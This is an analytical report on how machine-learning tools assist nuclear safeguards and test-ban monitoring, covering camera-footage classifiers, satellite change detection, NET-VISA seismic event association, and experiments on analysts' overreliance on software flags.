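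Two further techniques reduce the number of pictures the inspector has to label. In active learning, the software chooses which pictures the inspector should label, usually those it is least certain about, where p is near 0.5. In label propagation, it copies the inspector's label to similar pictures. For example, after the inspector labels one picture of a cask hanging from a crane, the software can apply the same label to the nearly identical pictures before and after it.

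Both techniques have weaknesses that matter in safeguards. If the inspector labels a picture wrongly, label propagation copies the mistake to other pictures. Active learning may never select a picture that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. If someone removes fuel in an unfamiliar container and the classifier gives the picture a probability of 2%, the inspector may not see it during training. Active learning also selects unusually hard pictures, so the classifier's score on them is a poor estimate of its recall. To estimate recall properly, inspectors need a separate set of footage that they have reviewed in full.

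Casado-Coscolla and colleagues, who included inspectorate staff, ran a validation campaign at the inspectorates. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes quick initial training on limited data, followed by lengthy testing and validation with inspectors. Some of the work therefore moves from reviewing footage to preparing the software.

An inspectorate that wants to use the tool should ask for recall at each camera, because an average can hide bad results. If 400 classifiers have an average recall of 97%, 20 of them could each be missing half the relevant events at their cameras while the other 380 find 99.5%. Each classifier also needs a fresh check when someone moves the camera, changes the lighting or introduces a new type of container. The upkeep of such systems now concerns the IAEA too, whose *Symposium on International Safeguards 2026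 / Scientific Programme* (2026) lists the oversight and lifecycle management of AI tools among its topics.

### From 700 events to 11

The JRC announced in May 2026 that the Model Trainer can cut the number of events needing "focused manual review" by 98%, from 700 in six months to 11. It also said that the tool still finds everything that matters and saves inspectors' time without lowering the quality of the results. Euratom inspectors are now introducing the tool at installations across the EU.

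Seven hundred events in six months is fewer than four a day. The EU has about 100 nuclear power plants and many other installations, so the figure probably comes from one camera or one facility. The Joint Research Centre does not identify the site or explain where the original 700 came from. They may have been scene changes flagged by older motion detection, since the announcement contrasts the new method with hours of "nothing or false alarms". In that case, the 98% depends heavily on how crude the older filter was. If motion detection had flagged 7,000 scene changes and the new tool had flagged the same 11 events, the reduction would have been 99.8%, even though the tool was no better.

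Inspectors cannot tell from the number of flags how many relevant events the software missed, but the number does set an upper limit on recall, because 11 flags can contain at most 11 relevant events. If there were 15 among the 700, recall could be no higher than 73%. As a quick check, inspectors can count the movements the operator declared for the same place and period. If the operator declared 14 separate movements and the software flagged 11 events, inspectors should look for the other three, though one event may cover more than one movement. This check cannot find undeclared movements.

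Even a perfect result on so few relevant events would leave a good deal of doubt about the detector's recall. Suppose inspectors reviewed all 700 events and confirmed that only the 11 flagged ones were relevant. A detector with a true recall of just 76% would still flag all 11 about one time in twenty.

The announcement also does not state what happens to the other 689 events. The JRC says inspectors keep full control over the outcome, and "focused" review of 11 events may mean that they still look quickly at the rest. If they do not, an inspectorate can limit the risk by reviewing a random sample of the 689. The sample size determines how many relevant events could remain undiscovered.

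The JRC counted only events, and the hours spent on review may fall by a very different amount. Suppose all 11 flagged events are relevant and each takes 30 minutes to review and compare with the operator's records. The table shows how the time saved depends on how long an inspector needs to dismiss each of the other 689 events. The last column assumes that inspectors spend 20 hours labelling pictures and validating the classifier.

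| Time to dismiss one event | Hours to review all 700 | Hours to review the 11 | Saving | Time to recover the 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 7.4 | 5.5 | 26% | About 5 years |
| 30 seconds | 11.2 | 5.5 | 51% | About 21 months |
| 2 minutes | 28.5 | 5.5 | 81% | About 5 months |

If an inspector can dismiss an event in ten seconds, reviewing all 689 takes less than two hours every six months, so the agency gains little by skipping them and might do better to keep reviewing everything. If each event takes two minutes, the case for the software is much stronger, provided its recall is good.

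Euratom could settle both questions while introducing the tool. One group of inspectors could review all the events from a period while another reviewed only the flagged ones, and the inspectorate could compare the hours each group spent and the relevant events it found. Without this comparison, the 98% is good evidence that the software shortens the list, but weak evidence that it finds everything that matters.

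### Searching footage by text

The IAEA's detector and the Model Trainer look for things they have been trained to find. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, lets an analyst look for something new by describing it in words. It uses multimodal foundation models, which are large models trained on more than one kind of data, in this case pictures and text.

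Such a model converts both pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture and a phrase that describes it have similar lists. An analyst might type "yellow container hanging from a crane", and the software would rank the pictures by similarity to that phrase. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, u and v:

similarity = (u·v) ÷ (|u| |v|)

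A higher value means a closer match. No one has to label pictures of yellow containers first. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, which summarises a January 2025 workshop, notes that pretrained multimodal models can give useful results with very little labelled data.

Puyleart and colleagues tried their tools during a training exercise, using images similar to those from safeguards cameras. The software processed the images overnight, and the team presented the results on the last day. Participants liked being able to search by text. Their approval suggests that analysts would use such a tool, but it doesn't show how many relevant images a search finds or how much time it saves.

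Text search seems best for following up a specific question. If an inspector finds a broken seal on a door, for example, searching for people or tools near that door could be much faster than watching a month of footage. Text search is less suitable as the only method of routine review because the analyst has to think of the right thing to search for.

A search also returns a top result even when the footage contains nothing relevant, a problem that participants in the IAEA's workshop discussed as "Knowing When You Don't Know". The similarity score helps only a little, because a good match for one phrase may score lower than a poor match for another. An analyst who finds no cask in the first 50 pictures cannot rule out one further down.

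The wording of a search can also affect its results. *Surprisingly Fragile* (Stewart, Horawalavithana and colleagues, 2024) found that multimodal models could perform worse when a prompt's wording differed even slightly from their training data, although further training helped. An analyst looking for a cask should therefore also try "flask", "drum" and "container", and combine the results.

### Comparing satellite images

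*AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) reports that the IAEA acquired 556 satellite images in 2017 and 1,768 in 2023. By 2025 the number was above 2,800. Analysts use the images to check declarations, look for undeclared sites, follow decommissioned facilities and plan inspections. Vapour from a plant's cooling towers or the warm water it discharges can also help them estimate how much nuclear material the plant uses or produces.

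Much of this work is comparing images taken at different times. Change-detection software matches each pixel, or each object such as a building, with its counterpart in an earlier image and measures the difference. The analyst then works out whether a flagged change is related to nuclear activity.

Pixel-by-pixel comparison produces many false alarms. An image of an area 10 km square, with pixels 50 cm across, contains 400 million pixels. If shadows, weather and small alignment errors make only 0.01% of them appear to have changed, the software flags 40,000 pixels. Developers can reduce this number by grouping neighbouring pixels and ignoring small groups. But a ventilation shaft two metres across covers only about a dozen pixels, so a rule that removes most of the false alarms could also remove a clue to an underground facility.

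Supervised detectors could learn to ignore shadows and look for particular structures, but they need labelled examples. Satellite imagery is plentiful, but few images show undeclared nuclear activity. Parada and colleagues explain that there are few historical cases, some of the images are sensitive, and a state could pursue such activity in many ways. Labelling also requires an expert who knows what the structures are for. The experts at the IAEA's workshop advised the agency to build its own benchmarks for satellite analysis to test models under safeguards conditions. A model that scores well on public images of houses and roads may still fail to recognise an enrichment plant.

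Someone may also have altered the image. Parada and colleagues describe a Swedish state agency that hid a government organisation's headquarters on aerial photographs by covering the buildings with trees and fields. States could now use AI to forge satellite images, either to conceal their own activities or to incriminate another country. A forged building might at least produce a flag for an analyst to investigate, but if someone removes a new building from an image, the software finds no change to flag. Analysts can reduce this risk by comparing images from independent suppliers. They also need to establish the origin of images that outsiders send to the IAEA, because information from outsiders has prompted some of its investigations into undeclared activities.

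New sensors will give analysts more to review. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) gives high priority to using radar, thermal infrared and other kinds of satellite data. Radar works at night and through cloud, which allows more frequent observation. An agency that watched 50 sites weekly would have about 2,600 images a year to compare with earlier ones, while daily observation would produce more than 18,000. Change detection could make that volume manageable without reducing analysts' hours. The benefit would then be earlier and wider detection, which an agency should not count as a saving in staff.

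### Ranking open-source information

The IAEA's Open-Source Information System (OSIS) continuously collects public material from the web for analysts to review, tag and annotate. Subject specialists validate the information before colleagues combine it with inspection results and the state's declarations.

Analysts often search this material by keyword, which finds only documents that contain the chosen terms. A paper on the vibration of fast-spinning rotors might be relevant to uranium enrichment without including the word "centrifuge". To help with this, the IAEA has built prototype software that ranks new documents by their predicted relevance. Another prototype sorts documents by the part of the nuclear fuel cycle they concern, such as enrichment or the reprocessing of spent fuel.

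Ranking helps only with documents that the system has collected. Suppose OSIS collects 60% of the relevant documents, the ranking places 90% of those high enough for someone to read, and analysts recognise 90% of the relevant ones they read. The agency then finds 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 49%, of the relevant documents. A perfect ranking would raise this to 54%, whereas collecting 80% of the documents would raise it to 65%. Covering more languages or journals may therefore help more than improving the ranking. The IAEA says it wants to improve how it processes multilingual information, including on its secure network, which has no outside connection.

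If developers train ranking software on analysts' past choices of relevant documents, it will favour the topics, institutions and languages those analysts already followed. A document about an unfamiliar route to a weapon could end up near the bottom. To find out how often this happens, an agency would need analysts to read some low-ranked documents as well.

Large language models could also summarise documents or answer questions about them. But they can invent plausible but false information, which the IAEA's workshop report describes as an inevitable feature of current generative AI. One partial remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a library and gives them to the model along with the question. The answer can include references, so an analyst can check it against the originals. However, if the search misses an important passage, checking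 the references will not reveal the omission. The workshop's experts suggested that the agency also consider smaller, more transparent models for retrieving and classifying documents.

Someone who understood the ranking could also fabricate documents that score highly and use up analysts' time. The software that organises such information can itself become the subject of dispute, as happened with the IAEA's MOSAIC system.

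The workshop report credits AI with gains in prioritising open-source information, but it gives no figures. Nor do Parada and colleagues report any measured saving of time, either here or in satellite work. Agencies could borrow a measure from medical research, where software ranks studies for people who compile reviews of the literature. Called "work saved over sampling", it compares the ranking with reading documents in random order:

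work saved = share of documents left unread − (1 − recall)

If analysts find 95% of the relevant documents after reading the top 300 of 1,000, they have left 70% unread. With a random order, they could have left 5% unread for the same recall, so the ranking has saved 65% of the work. To calculate this figure, the agency needs at least one collection that analysts have read in full.

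## Reviewing automatic event lists in nuclear-test monitoring

At the test-ban treaty's International Data Centre, analysts review every event on the software's list and then search for events it missed. Safeguards inspectors who open only flagged footage do not look for what the software missed. The centre also keeps its automatic lists alongside the corrected ones, so the software's mistakes are easier to count there than in safeguards.

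### From signals to event lists

Software first processes each station's data separately. At a seismic station, it marks a signal when the average motion over a short window rises well above the average over a longer one. It then measures when the signal arrived, how strong it was, which direction it came from and how fast it crossed the station. The speed helps estimate how far away the source was.

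Other software then groups signals from different stations into events and repeats this as more data come in. The first Standard Event List, SEL1, is ready after an hour and draws on the hydroacoustic stations and the primary seismic stations, which transmit continuously. SEL2 follows after four hours and adds infrasound, which travels slowly, and recordings from auxiliary seismic stations. SEL3, after six hours, adds data that arrived late. Analysts work from SEL3, and the centre's timetable allows about two days for the reviewed bulletin.

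Auxiliary stations send recordings only on request, and the software requests them for events it has already listed. So if SEL1 misses an event, the centre may never collect the auxiliary recordings that would have helped the software find it for a later list, or helped an analyst find it.

Many of the events proposed in SEL1, the first automatic list, are wrong. Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, in *Identifying Misformed Events Using Classification Techniques and Likelihood-Based Model Fit Scores*, found that fewer than half of the SEL1 events from 2014 to 2023 appeared in the analysts' fullest bulletin.

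### What analysts change

An analyst checking an event on SEL3 may correct an arrival time, change the wave-type label, add a signal the software missed or remove one that does not belong to the event. Sometimes the software has split one large earthquake into several events, or merged two events into one. The analyst rejects an event if its signals are invalid or too few stations recorded it.

In *Assessment of the impact of interactive analysis on Primary Array Seismic stations* (2025), Alamneh, Qorbani Chegeni and colleagues counted these corrections for one group of stations, the primary seismic arrays. In 2023 analysts added 73,937 signals to SEL3 events and removed 30,603. They also relabelled 117,034, changed the arrival times of 115,695 and remeasured the direction and speed of 79,835. Together, these come to more than 1,100 changes a day, though one signal may account for several.

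Saragiotis, Le Bras and colleagues reported in *Machine learning prospects for automatic SHI processing* that analysts changed more than 300,000 arrival times across the network in 2020, or 73% of the total. They estimated that these corrections take about half a person-year at ten seconds each. Their slides give 875 person-days, but the arithmetic yields 875 hours. Some corrections take much longer because the analyst has to work out the signal's direction again.

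The Late Event Bulletin contains every event that analysts save. The Reviewed Event Bulletin, the centre's main product, contains only those that at least three primary stations recorded with enough consistent measurements. *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*, by Ali and Alamneh, reports that from 2000 to 2024 the first bulletin listed 1,019,870 events and the second 815,005. North Korea's six announced nuclear tests were among these events, so known tests made up about six in every million events in the Late Event Bulletin.

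After reviewing SEL3, analysts scan for events the software missed. Ali and Alamneh found that about 17% of the events in the Reviewed Event Bulletin come from this scanning. Most of the events found this way are below magnitude 4, and the software misses them most often in regions with high background noise. Small events can still cause serious disputes, as one beneath the Kara Sea did in 1997.

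Software guides much of this search too. One tool shows when waves from a possible event should have reached each station, and another proposes events that SEL3 missed. Analysts also look at the raw traces, particularly after large earthquakes or in regions of interest, but they don't systematically read every trace from every station. They can therefore miss a weak event that none of the tools suggests, just as reviewers can miss an event in unflagged camera footage.

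A large earthquake gives analysts more events to review and makes other events harder to find. *Threshold Monitoring at SnT2025* reports that the magnitude 8.8 Kamchatka earthquake of 29 July 2025 and its aftershocks significantly reduced the network's ability to detect other events for several hours. More analysts could have cleared the backlog faster but could not have recovered a small signal hidden by much larger ones.

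### Grouping signals into one event

The centre has run its older grouping software, Global Association, since 2001. The software divides the Earth into grid cells and, for each cell, looks for signals that could be the first to arrive from a source there. It then adds other signals whose times, directions and strengths are consistent with that source. One signal can belong to many candidate events, and the software filters the candidates using a long set of rules with many settings that are difficult to tune.

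Suppose, for example, that software is testing whether an event happened at a particular place at 12:00:00.

| Station | Expected arrival | Recorded signal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12:06:08 | 12:06:10 | 2 seconds late |
| B | 12:08:21 | 12:08:20 | 1 second early |
| C | 12:10:06 | 12:10:05 | 1 second early |
| D | 12:04:30 | None | – |

Three signals fit the candidate event closely, so a method that checks only for agreement would probably keep it. But station D, the nearest to the supposed source, recorded nothing. The three signals may have come from unrelated sources and agreed by chance. Global Association relies almost entirely on the signals that stations record, so it would give little weight to the missing signal at D.

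The newer software, NET-VISA (Network Processing Vertically Integrated Seismic Analysis), uses Bayesian inference, which combines how likely an event was beforehand with how well it explains the data. In simplified form:

score = prior odds × evidence from A × evidence from B × evidence from C × evidence from D

Suppose the prior odds of such an event at that place and time are 1 to 1,000. Each of the three signals is 20 times as probable if the event happened as it would be by coincidence. Station D would miss such an event only 5% of the time, so its silence multiplies the score by 0.05. The result is 0.001 × 20 × 20 × 20 × 0.05 = 0.4. NET-VISA discards candidates that score below one, so it would drop this event. If D had been out of service, its silence would not affect the score, which would be 8, high enough to keep the event.

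NET-VISA considers all candidate events together, because a signal assigned to one event cannot also belong to another. It creates candidates from single signals, moves signals between them, adjusts each event's location, time and magnitude, deletes weak candidates and repeats the process. It also allows for false signals and for coda, the vibrations that follow an earlier wave. It cannot try every combination, so it outputs the most probable set of events it has found.

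NET-VISA uses events that analysts have reviewed to learn how sensitive and accurate each station is. The prior odds for each place come from a map of past earthquakes, with a small probability added everywhere so that no place has zero odds. The map could lower the score of a secret test in a region without earthquakes. In the example with D out of service, a place with prior odds ten times lower would score 0.8 instead of 8, and the software would drop the event.

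The map matters much less when many stations record an event. In a trial on 2013 data, NET-VISA gave that year's North Korean test an event score of 821.5 and a location score of −12.7, both on a logarithmic scale. The risk is greatest for small events with few signals.

### What NET-VISA added

Before the centre put NET-VISA into routine use, two analysts tested its proposals. In the first test, they examined 116 additional events that NET-VISA proposed from three days of data the centre had already reviewed and scanned. They accepted 42 for the Late Event Bulletin, of which 6 also met the stricter standard of the Reviewed Event Bulletin. In the second test, they removed the events found by scanning from five other days and examined 177 proposals. They accepted 75, including 33 that met the stricter standard. The first test is stronger evidence that NET-VISA finds events people miss, because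 the centre had already completed its normal search of those data.

All analysts have used NET-VISA since January 2018. They finish reviewing SEL3, then press a button to see events that only NET-VISA found. At first NET-VISA used only data from primary seismic stations, but from June 2018 it used all the seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound data (Le Bras, Arora and colleagues, 2019, *The machine-learning tool NET-VISA from cradle to adulthood*).

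*Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, an internal 2023 study by Ali, Qorbani and colleagues, measured the effect by comparing two 1,200-day periods before the change with one of the same length after it. The Late Event Bulletin grew by about 4.6%, an average of seven events a day, and the number of events found by scanning rose by 17.9%.

This was a comparison over time, not a controlled trial, so some of the increase may have other causes. The number of SEL3 events fell slightly in the last period, which Ali and colleagues attribute to lower seismicity. Lower seismicity would tend to hide a benefit from NET-VISA, so it does not explain the increase. The 4.6% figure is for the Late Event Bulletin, which includes events too poorly recorded for the main bulletin. In the three-day test, only one in seven of the additional events met the main bulletin's stricter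 standard.

### The cost in analyst time

Ali and colleagues counted the events gained, but not the hours spent or the number of proposals that analysts rejected. In the early tests, the two analysts rejected 74 of 116 proposals in the first test and 102 of 177 in the second, or between 1.4 and 1.8 for each one they accepted. If this ratio held in routine use, seven extra events a day would come with 10 to 12 rejected proposals. If each rejection took 5 minutes and each new event took 15 minutes to complete, the extra list would take the team a little under three hours a day.

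For an earthquake catalogue, seven more small events may not justify the time spent on them. A test-ban monitor has more reason to examine them, because a small or muffled nuclear test could resemble a small earthquake.

NET-VISA's events tend to include more of the stations that recorded them, so analysts have fewer signals to add. But analysts get little of this benefit while they must start from Global Association's list. Ali and colleagues therefore recommended starting from NET-VISA's list instead, which they expected to reduce scanning time.

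### The switch to NET-VISA

Member states have now agreed to that change. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) states that Working Group B, the states' forum on verification, accepted NET-VISA's list as the new starting point for analysts. NORSAR (2025), a Norwegian institute that runs six of the monitoring stations, says the group met just before a scientific conference in September 2025. The annual report does not give a date for the switch.

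NET-VISA's list will probably not shorten the review of proposed events. From January 2018 to April 2021, NET-VISA listed about 186 events a day and SEL3 about 163. In one year of this period, about 53% of NET-VISA's events and 56% of SEL3's had no match in the Reviewed Event Bulletin. If those shares held throughout, NET-VISA produced about 98 unmatched and 88 matched events a day, compared with 91 and 72 for SEL3. Analysts would therefore have slightly more events to discard but far fewer to find themselves. Some unmatched events are real and may appear in the Late Event Bulletin.

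The version of NET-VISA that the states accepted also learns from about ten years of data, instead of retraining every week on the latest few months of reviewed events. Experts had feared that an error during retraining could interrupt operations, as Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues explain in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*. In a test covering 13 May to 8 July, the change raised the share of Late Event Bulletin events that NET-VISA found from 77% to 78%. The main benefit is stability, since the improvement in detection is so small.

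Shashkin and colleagues judged the change with a combined error measure that counts a missed event about ten times as heavily as a false one. That weighting may be reasonable for earthquakes, but missing a nuclear test would do far more harm than listing ten false events that an analyst can delete.

Other software could reduce the number of poor proposals. *Improved Automatic Seismic Bulletins Via Likelihood-Based Model Fit Scores for Classification* presents a classifier that checks whether the stations that should have recorded an event did so. On a year of SEL1 events, it identified more than 72% of the false ones while wrongly marking 5% of the valid ones. If half of 1,000 events were false, it would correctly mark at least 360 and wrongly mark 25. The risk of losing those 25 valid events is a good reason not to let the classifier delete events automatically. It could still save time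 by displaying a warning beside an event, and the low-scoring events that analysts kept were often a sign of faulty data.

At first, deep learning is more likely to change the steps before NET-VISA than NET-VISA itself. By 2021 the centre had started testing neural networks that correct arrival times, estimate a signal's direction or separate signals from noise. Better input would help both NET-VISA and Global Association, because they use the same detected signals and cannot use any that the station software did not mark. Researchers have also built neural networks for the grouping step, such as the one in *Earthquake Phase Association with Graph Neural Networks* (2022), which locates sources and assigns signals to them at the same time. The CTBTO's annual report does not name a deep-learning successor to NET-VISA.

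### Scoring software against analysts' bulletins

Developers usually test event software by comparing its list with the analysts' bulletin. But analysts make that bulletin by correcting an automatic list, so the comparison favours the software that produced that list.

Suppose 100 real events occur. Program X finds 70 of them and program Y finds 80, with 60 in common. Analysts start from X's list, confirm all 70 of its real events and find 6 more by scanning, 5 of which are also on Y's list. Their bulletin has 76 events. Measured against it, X appears to have found 70 of the 76, or 92%, and Y only 65, or 86%, although Y found more of the real events. The comparison also counts 15 of Y's real events as false alarms because they are missing from the bulletin.

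Until 2018 this bias worked against NET-VISA, because analysts started from Global Association's list. Since then they have also seen NET-VISA's proposals, so comparisons with newer bulletins are harder to interpret. From July 2018 to July 2019, NET-VISA's list contained about 86% of the events in the Reviewed Event Bulletin, and SEL3 contained about 70%. Some events were in the bulletin only because NET-VISA had proposed them.

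An automatic program's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the event list used as the reference. *Global and Local Scale High-Resolution Seismic Event Catalogs*, by Young, Linville and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, compares their grouping program, PEDAL, with Global Association. Scored against the Late Event Bulletin, PEDAL missed about 100 fewer events than Global Association and produced about 30 fewer false ones. When the team examined the PEDAL events counted as false, many turned out to be real. An expert analyst then went through the same two weeks of data from May 2010 again, without a deadline or a minimum number of stations. The new catalogue listed 11,378 events, compared with 1,494 in the Late Event Bulletin. When the same output from both programs was scored against the new catalogue, PEDAL missed about 250 fewer events than Global Association and produced about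 350 fewer false ones.

The larger catalogue shows that "false" in such a comparison often means only that no analyst had saved the event. It isn't evidence that analysts failed at their task, because it includes events that only one station recorded, which the centre does not try to report.

Independent records of known events give a fairer test. Le Bras and colleagues took 292 events from 2013 that seismologists had located to within 5 km using other data. NET-VISA found 135 of them, the analysts' Late Event Bulletin had 126 and SEL3 had 99. This is good evidence that NET-VISA finds more real events than Global Association, and that it found some that analysts had missed. But it located them less accurately. For the 93 events on all three lists, NET-VISA's average error was 90 km, compared with 75 km for SEL3 and 19 km for the analysts. Of the 292 events, 144 were on none of the lists,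 and many of these were probably too small for a global network to detect.

The centre also tested its analysts during a wider trial in September 2024, by comparing three days of the Reviewed Event Bulletin with a baseline that an experienced team made separately some weeks later. *A comparison of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletins with a baseline* (Saragiotis, Fernando and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

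| Magnitude | Events in baseline | Also in the Reviewed Event Bulletin | Share (target 98%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 and above | 63 | 61 | 96.8% |
| 3.5 and above | 169 | 156 | 92.3% |
| All | 238 | 215 | 90.3% |

The bulletin fell short of the target at every level, though one more match would have met it at magnitude 4 and above. Of its 251 events, 36 (14%) were not in the baseline, against a limit of 4%. (The published figure of 16.7% divides by the number of matched events instead.) Saragiotis and colleagues consider comparisons at low magnitudes less meaningful because small events are so numerous. They estimate that magnitude 4 corresponds to an unconcealed explosion of 0.25 to 0.4 kilotons in hard rock.

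Both teams may have missed or invented events, so neither bulletin can be treated as the truth. Their disagreement also limits what a comparison with either bulletin can prove. If two groups of analysts differ on about a tenth of events, a one-point improvement in agreement with a single bulletin, such as the improvement from NET-VISA's longer training, may have little practical meaning. And if both teams began from an automatic list, an event missing from that list could easily be missing from both bulletins.

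Once analysts start from NET-VISA's list, the software will increasingly learn from events it proposed itself. An unusual type of event that it misses will seldom enter the bulletin, so later versions will have few examples to learn from. Ten years of training data slow this process but do not stop it. To check for it, the centre needs analysts to review some days of data without seeing NET-VISA's list.

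Almost all the events in each of these comparisons are earthquakes. In 2019 Le Bras and colleagues planned to add artificial explosions to the data, including one during a large aftershock sequence and one where the network is least sensitive. Such tests would show more directly whether NET-VISA can find the nuclear explosions the network was built to detect.

### Radionuclide spectra

Seismic signals can show that an explosion took place but cannot prove that it was nuclear. For that proof, the centre relies on its radionuclide stations, where a detector measures the radiation from an air sample and produces a spectrum showing how much radiation arrived at each energy. Different radioactive substances produce peaks at different energies. Xenon-133, a gas that nuclear explosions release, has a peak at 81 kiloelectronvolts.

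Software finds the peaks, matches them to substances and estimates the amount of each. An analyst then checks whether the software missed a small peak, treated noise as a peak or chose the wrong substance where two peaks overlap. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) reports that new software for this review went into operation in the third quarter of 2024, as part of work to handle particles and gases on a single platform.

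The hardest part is often deciding whether a correctly identified substance may have come from a nuclear test. Nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release radioactive xenon, and the amount in the air varies greatly. Suppose one station normally measures between 0 and 5 units of xenon-133 and another almost never measures any. If a test adds 2 units at each, a flag based only on unusual amounts would catch it at the second station but could miss it at the first, where the total may still be within the normal range.

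Analysts can check the proportions of different xenon isotopes for further evidence and use weather models to work out where the air came from. The CTBTO is also measuring background xenon more closely, and in 2025 it operated three transportable detectors in Japan. Better knowledge of how the background normally varies could reduce false alarms, but a real release can still be too small to distinguish from the xenon already in the air.

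## How analysts come to rely on the software too much

Test-ban analysts also search the data that software has not flagged. An inspector with a list of flagged footage could do the same, but may skip the rest or search it less well than someone who never saw the flags. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories measured this effect in experiments designed with safeguards in mind, mostly on members of the public. Studies of radiologists give some idea of whether trained professionals behave the same way.

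### Finding a T among Ls

In the letter-search experiments by Matzen and colleagues, each image contained ten grey letters on a cloudy background. The letters were L-like shapes with an off-centre crossbar, except that some images included a T, whose crossbar was centred. The team recruited participants online and paid them two dollars to judge 120 images as "Target Present" or "Target Absent". Participants never learned whether their answers were right.

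In Experiment 1, 37 people working without help judged 80.2% of images correctly and found about 74% of the Ts, the baseline given earlier. In Experiment 2, 208 others saw boxes that supposedly came from machine-learning software. The researchers told them that the boxes might sometimes be wrong and that they should give the correct answer regardless. The researchers set the software's accuracy at one of six levels, from 50% to 95% of images. Its errors were of three equally common kinds: an unmarked T, a box around an L in an image with no T, and a box around an L in an image with a T elsewhere.

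Participants' overall accuracy rose as the software became more accurate, from 87% with the worst version to 97% with the best. Even software that was wrong half the time helped, because it correctly boxed 32 of the 72 Ts and participants almost never rejected a correct box. If they found 99% of those 32 Ts and 65% of the other 40, they would find 80% of all the Ts, compared with 74% without the software.

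People using the software did worse than the unaided group on Ts that it left unmarked. They found 66% of these when the software was 70% accurate, 67% when it was 80% accurate and 52% when it was 90% accurate. The real gap may be larger, because participants in Experiment 2 needed a "master" qualification for consistently good online work and the unaided group did not.

The software also changed which Ts people overlooked. The 90% version failed to box 8 of the 72 Ts. If people found 52% of those 8 and 99% of the rest, they would overlook four or five Ts in total, compared with about 19 without the software. More than four in five of the overlooked Ts would be ones the software had missed. This is a clear improvement for most search tasks, but in safeguards, a state that learned what the software tends to miss could expect inspectors to overlook much of it too.

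At the end, participants estimated how often the software had been right. In the 50% group, those who guessed too high answered correctly on 67.0% of the images where the software was wrong. Those who judged its accuracy correctly scored 85.0% on these images, and those who guessed too low scored 78.5%. All three subgroups did equally well when the software was right. Too much faith in the software may have caused the participants' mistakes, but people who notice fewer of the software's errors will naturally rate it more highly. The comparison also included only about 35 people, divided into three subgroups.

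### More accurate software and less careful checking

Participants only had to look at the letter inside a wrong box to reject it. Even so, in Experiment 2 they rejected significantly fewer wrong boxes when the software was 95% accurate than when it was 50% accurate. They also answered faster when the software was more accurate. Matzen and colleagues concluded that people had become complacent.

Experiment 3 tested this further with 587 people and varied the mix of errors. The table compares both experiments. It leaves out images in which the software boxed an L and missed a T elsewhere, because a participant could correctly answer "Target Present" on those just by believing the wrong box. Each cell gives the results for software that was 70%, 80% and 90% accurate.

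| The software's errors | Unmarked Ts found | Wrong boxes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: equal mix of three kinds | 66%, 67%, 52% | 94%, 97%, 89% |
| Experiment 3: all misses | 48%, 43%, 37% | – |
| Experiment 3: two-thirds misses, one-third false alarms | 46%, 39%, 26% | 69%, 71%, 50% |
| Experiment 3: half misses, half false alarms | 41%, 30%, 36% | 66%, 58%, 62% |
| Experiment 3: one-third misses, two-thirds false alarms | 44%, 33%, 44% | 58%, 73%, 89% |
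| Experiment 3: all false alarms | – | 78%, 74%, 64% |

An earlier conference paper, *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2022), reported that people in two experiments noticed fewer errors as the software became more accurate. In the second experiment, all the software's errors were of one type. The fuller analysis in 2024 supports that claim only weakly. When all errors were of one type, people did notice fewer of them on average with more accurate software, but the effect of accuracy was not statistically significant.

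The mixed lists gave conflicting results. When two-thirds of the software's errors were misses, people found significantly fewer unmarked Ts at 90% accuracy than at 70%. But when two-thirds were false alarms, they rejected significantly more wrong boxes at 90% than at 70%. The experiments therefore give strong evidence that people overlook what the software misses, but only suggestive evidence that they become less careful as it gets more accurate.

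Seeing obvious errors may help keep people alert. At 90% accuracy, participants rejected 50% of wrong boxes when a third of the errors were false alarms, and 89% when two-thirds were. They also found more of the unmarked Ts in the second case (44% compared with 26%), though this difference could be due to chance. If seeing obvious errors does help, an inspector using a detector that almost never raises a false alarm would get few reminders that it can be wrong. But frequent false alarms cause their own problems, which the next section covers.

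### Why misses are harder to catch than false alarms

A false alarm shows the analyst where the software made a mistake. If the flag marks a failed lamp, the analyst sees this within seconds of opening the footage. To find something the software missed, the analyst has to search everything it left unflagged. A camera that takes a picture every five minutes produces 8,640 pictures in 30 days, and an unflagged flask might appear in six of them.

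It is also hard to know when to stop searching. Unaided participants could stop as soon as they found a T, but otherwise they had to decide when they had looked enough. An analyst who finds nothing in a month of footage cannot tell from that result alone whether the footage contains nothing relevant or the search missed something.

Response times in Experiment 3 suggest two causes of error. People who wrongly accepted a box answered faster than those who rejected it, so they had probably not looked closely. People who overlooked an unmarked T took about as long as those who found it, so many of them had apparently searched and missed it. Overreliance alone does not explain these misses, though a participant who expects to find nothing may search less thoroughly.

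In baseline figures from Gastelum and colleagues, people working without the software were correct on 90% of images without a T but only 72% of images with one. This accounts for part of the difference between the two kinds of error, so the software's effect is the change from those baselines. Measured this way, false alarms did little harm in the equal-mix experiment. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2021) reported that wrong boxes lowered accuracy on images without a T only at the highest software accuracy, while misses lowered accuracy on images with a T at every level.

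### What instructions and warnings changed

In Experiments 4 and 5, Matzen and colleagues added a final instruction before the task. They told the 303 people in Experiment 4 which images mattered most, and the 300 people in Experiment 5 which software errors to look out for. The table averages the results at 70%, 80% and 90% software accuracy.

| Final instruction | Unmarked Ts found | Wrong boxes rejected |
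|---|---|---|
| Judge all images correctly | 26% | 43% |
| Images with a T matter most | 31% | 49% |
| Images without a T matter most | 42% | 57% |
| Look out for any software error | 37% | 59% |
| Look out for false alarms | 29% | 47% |
| Look out for missed Ts | 31% | 43% |

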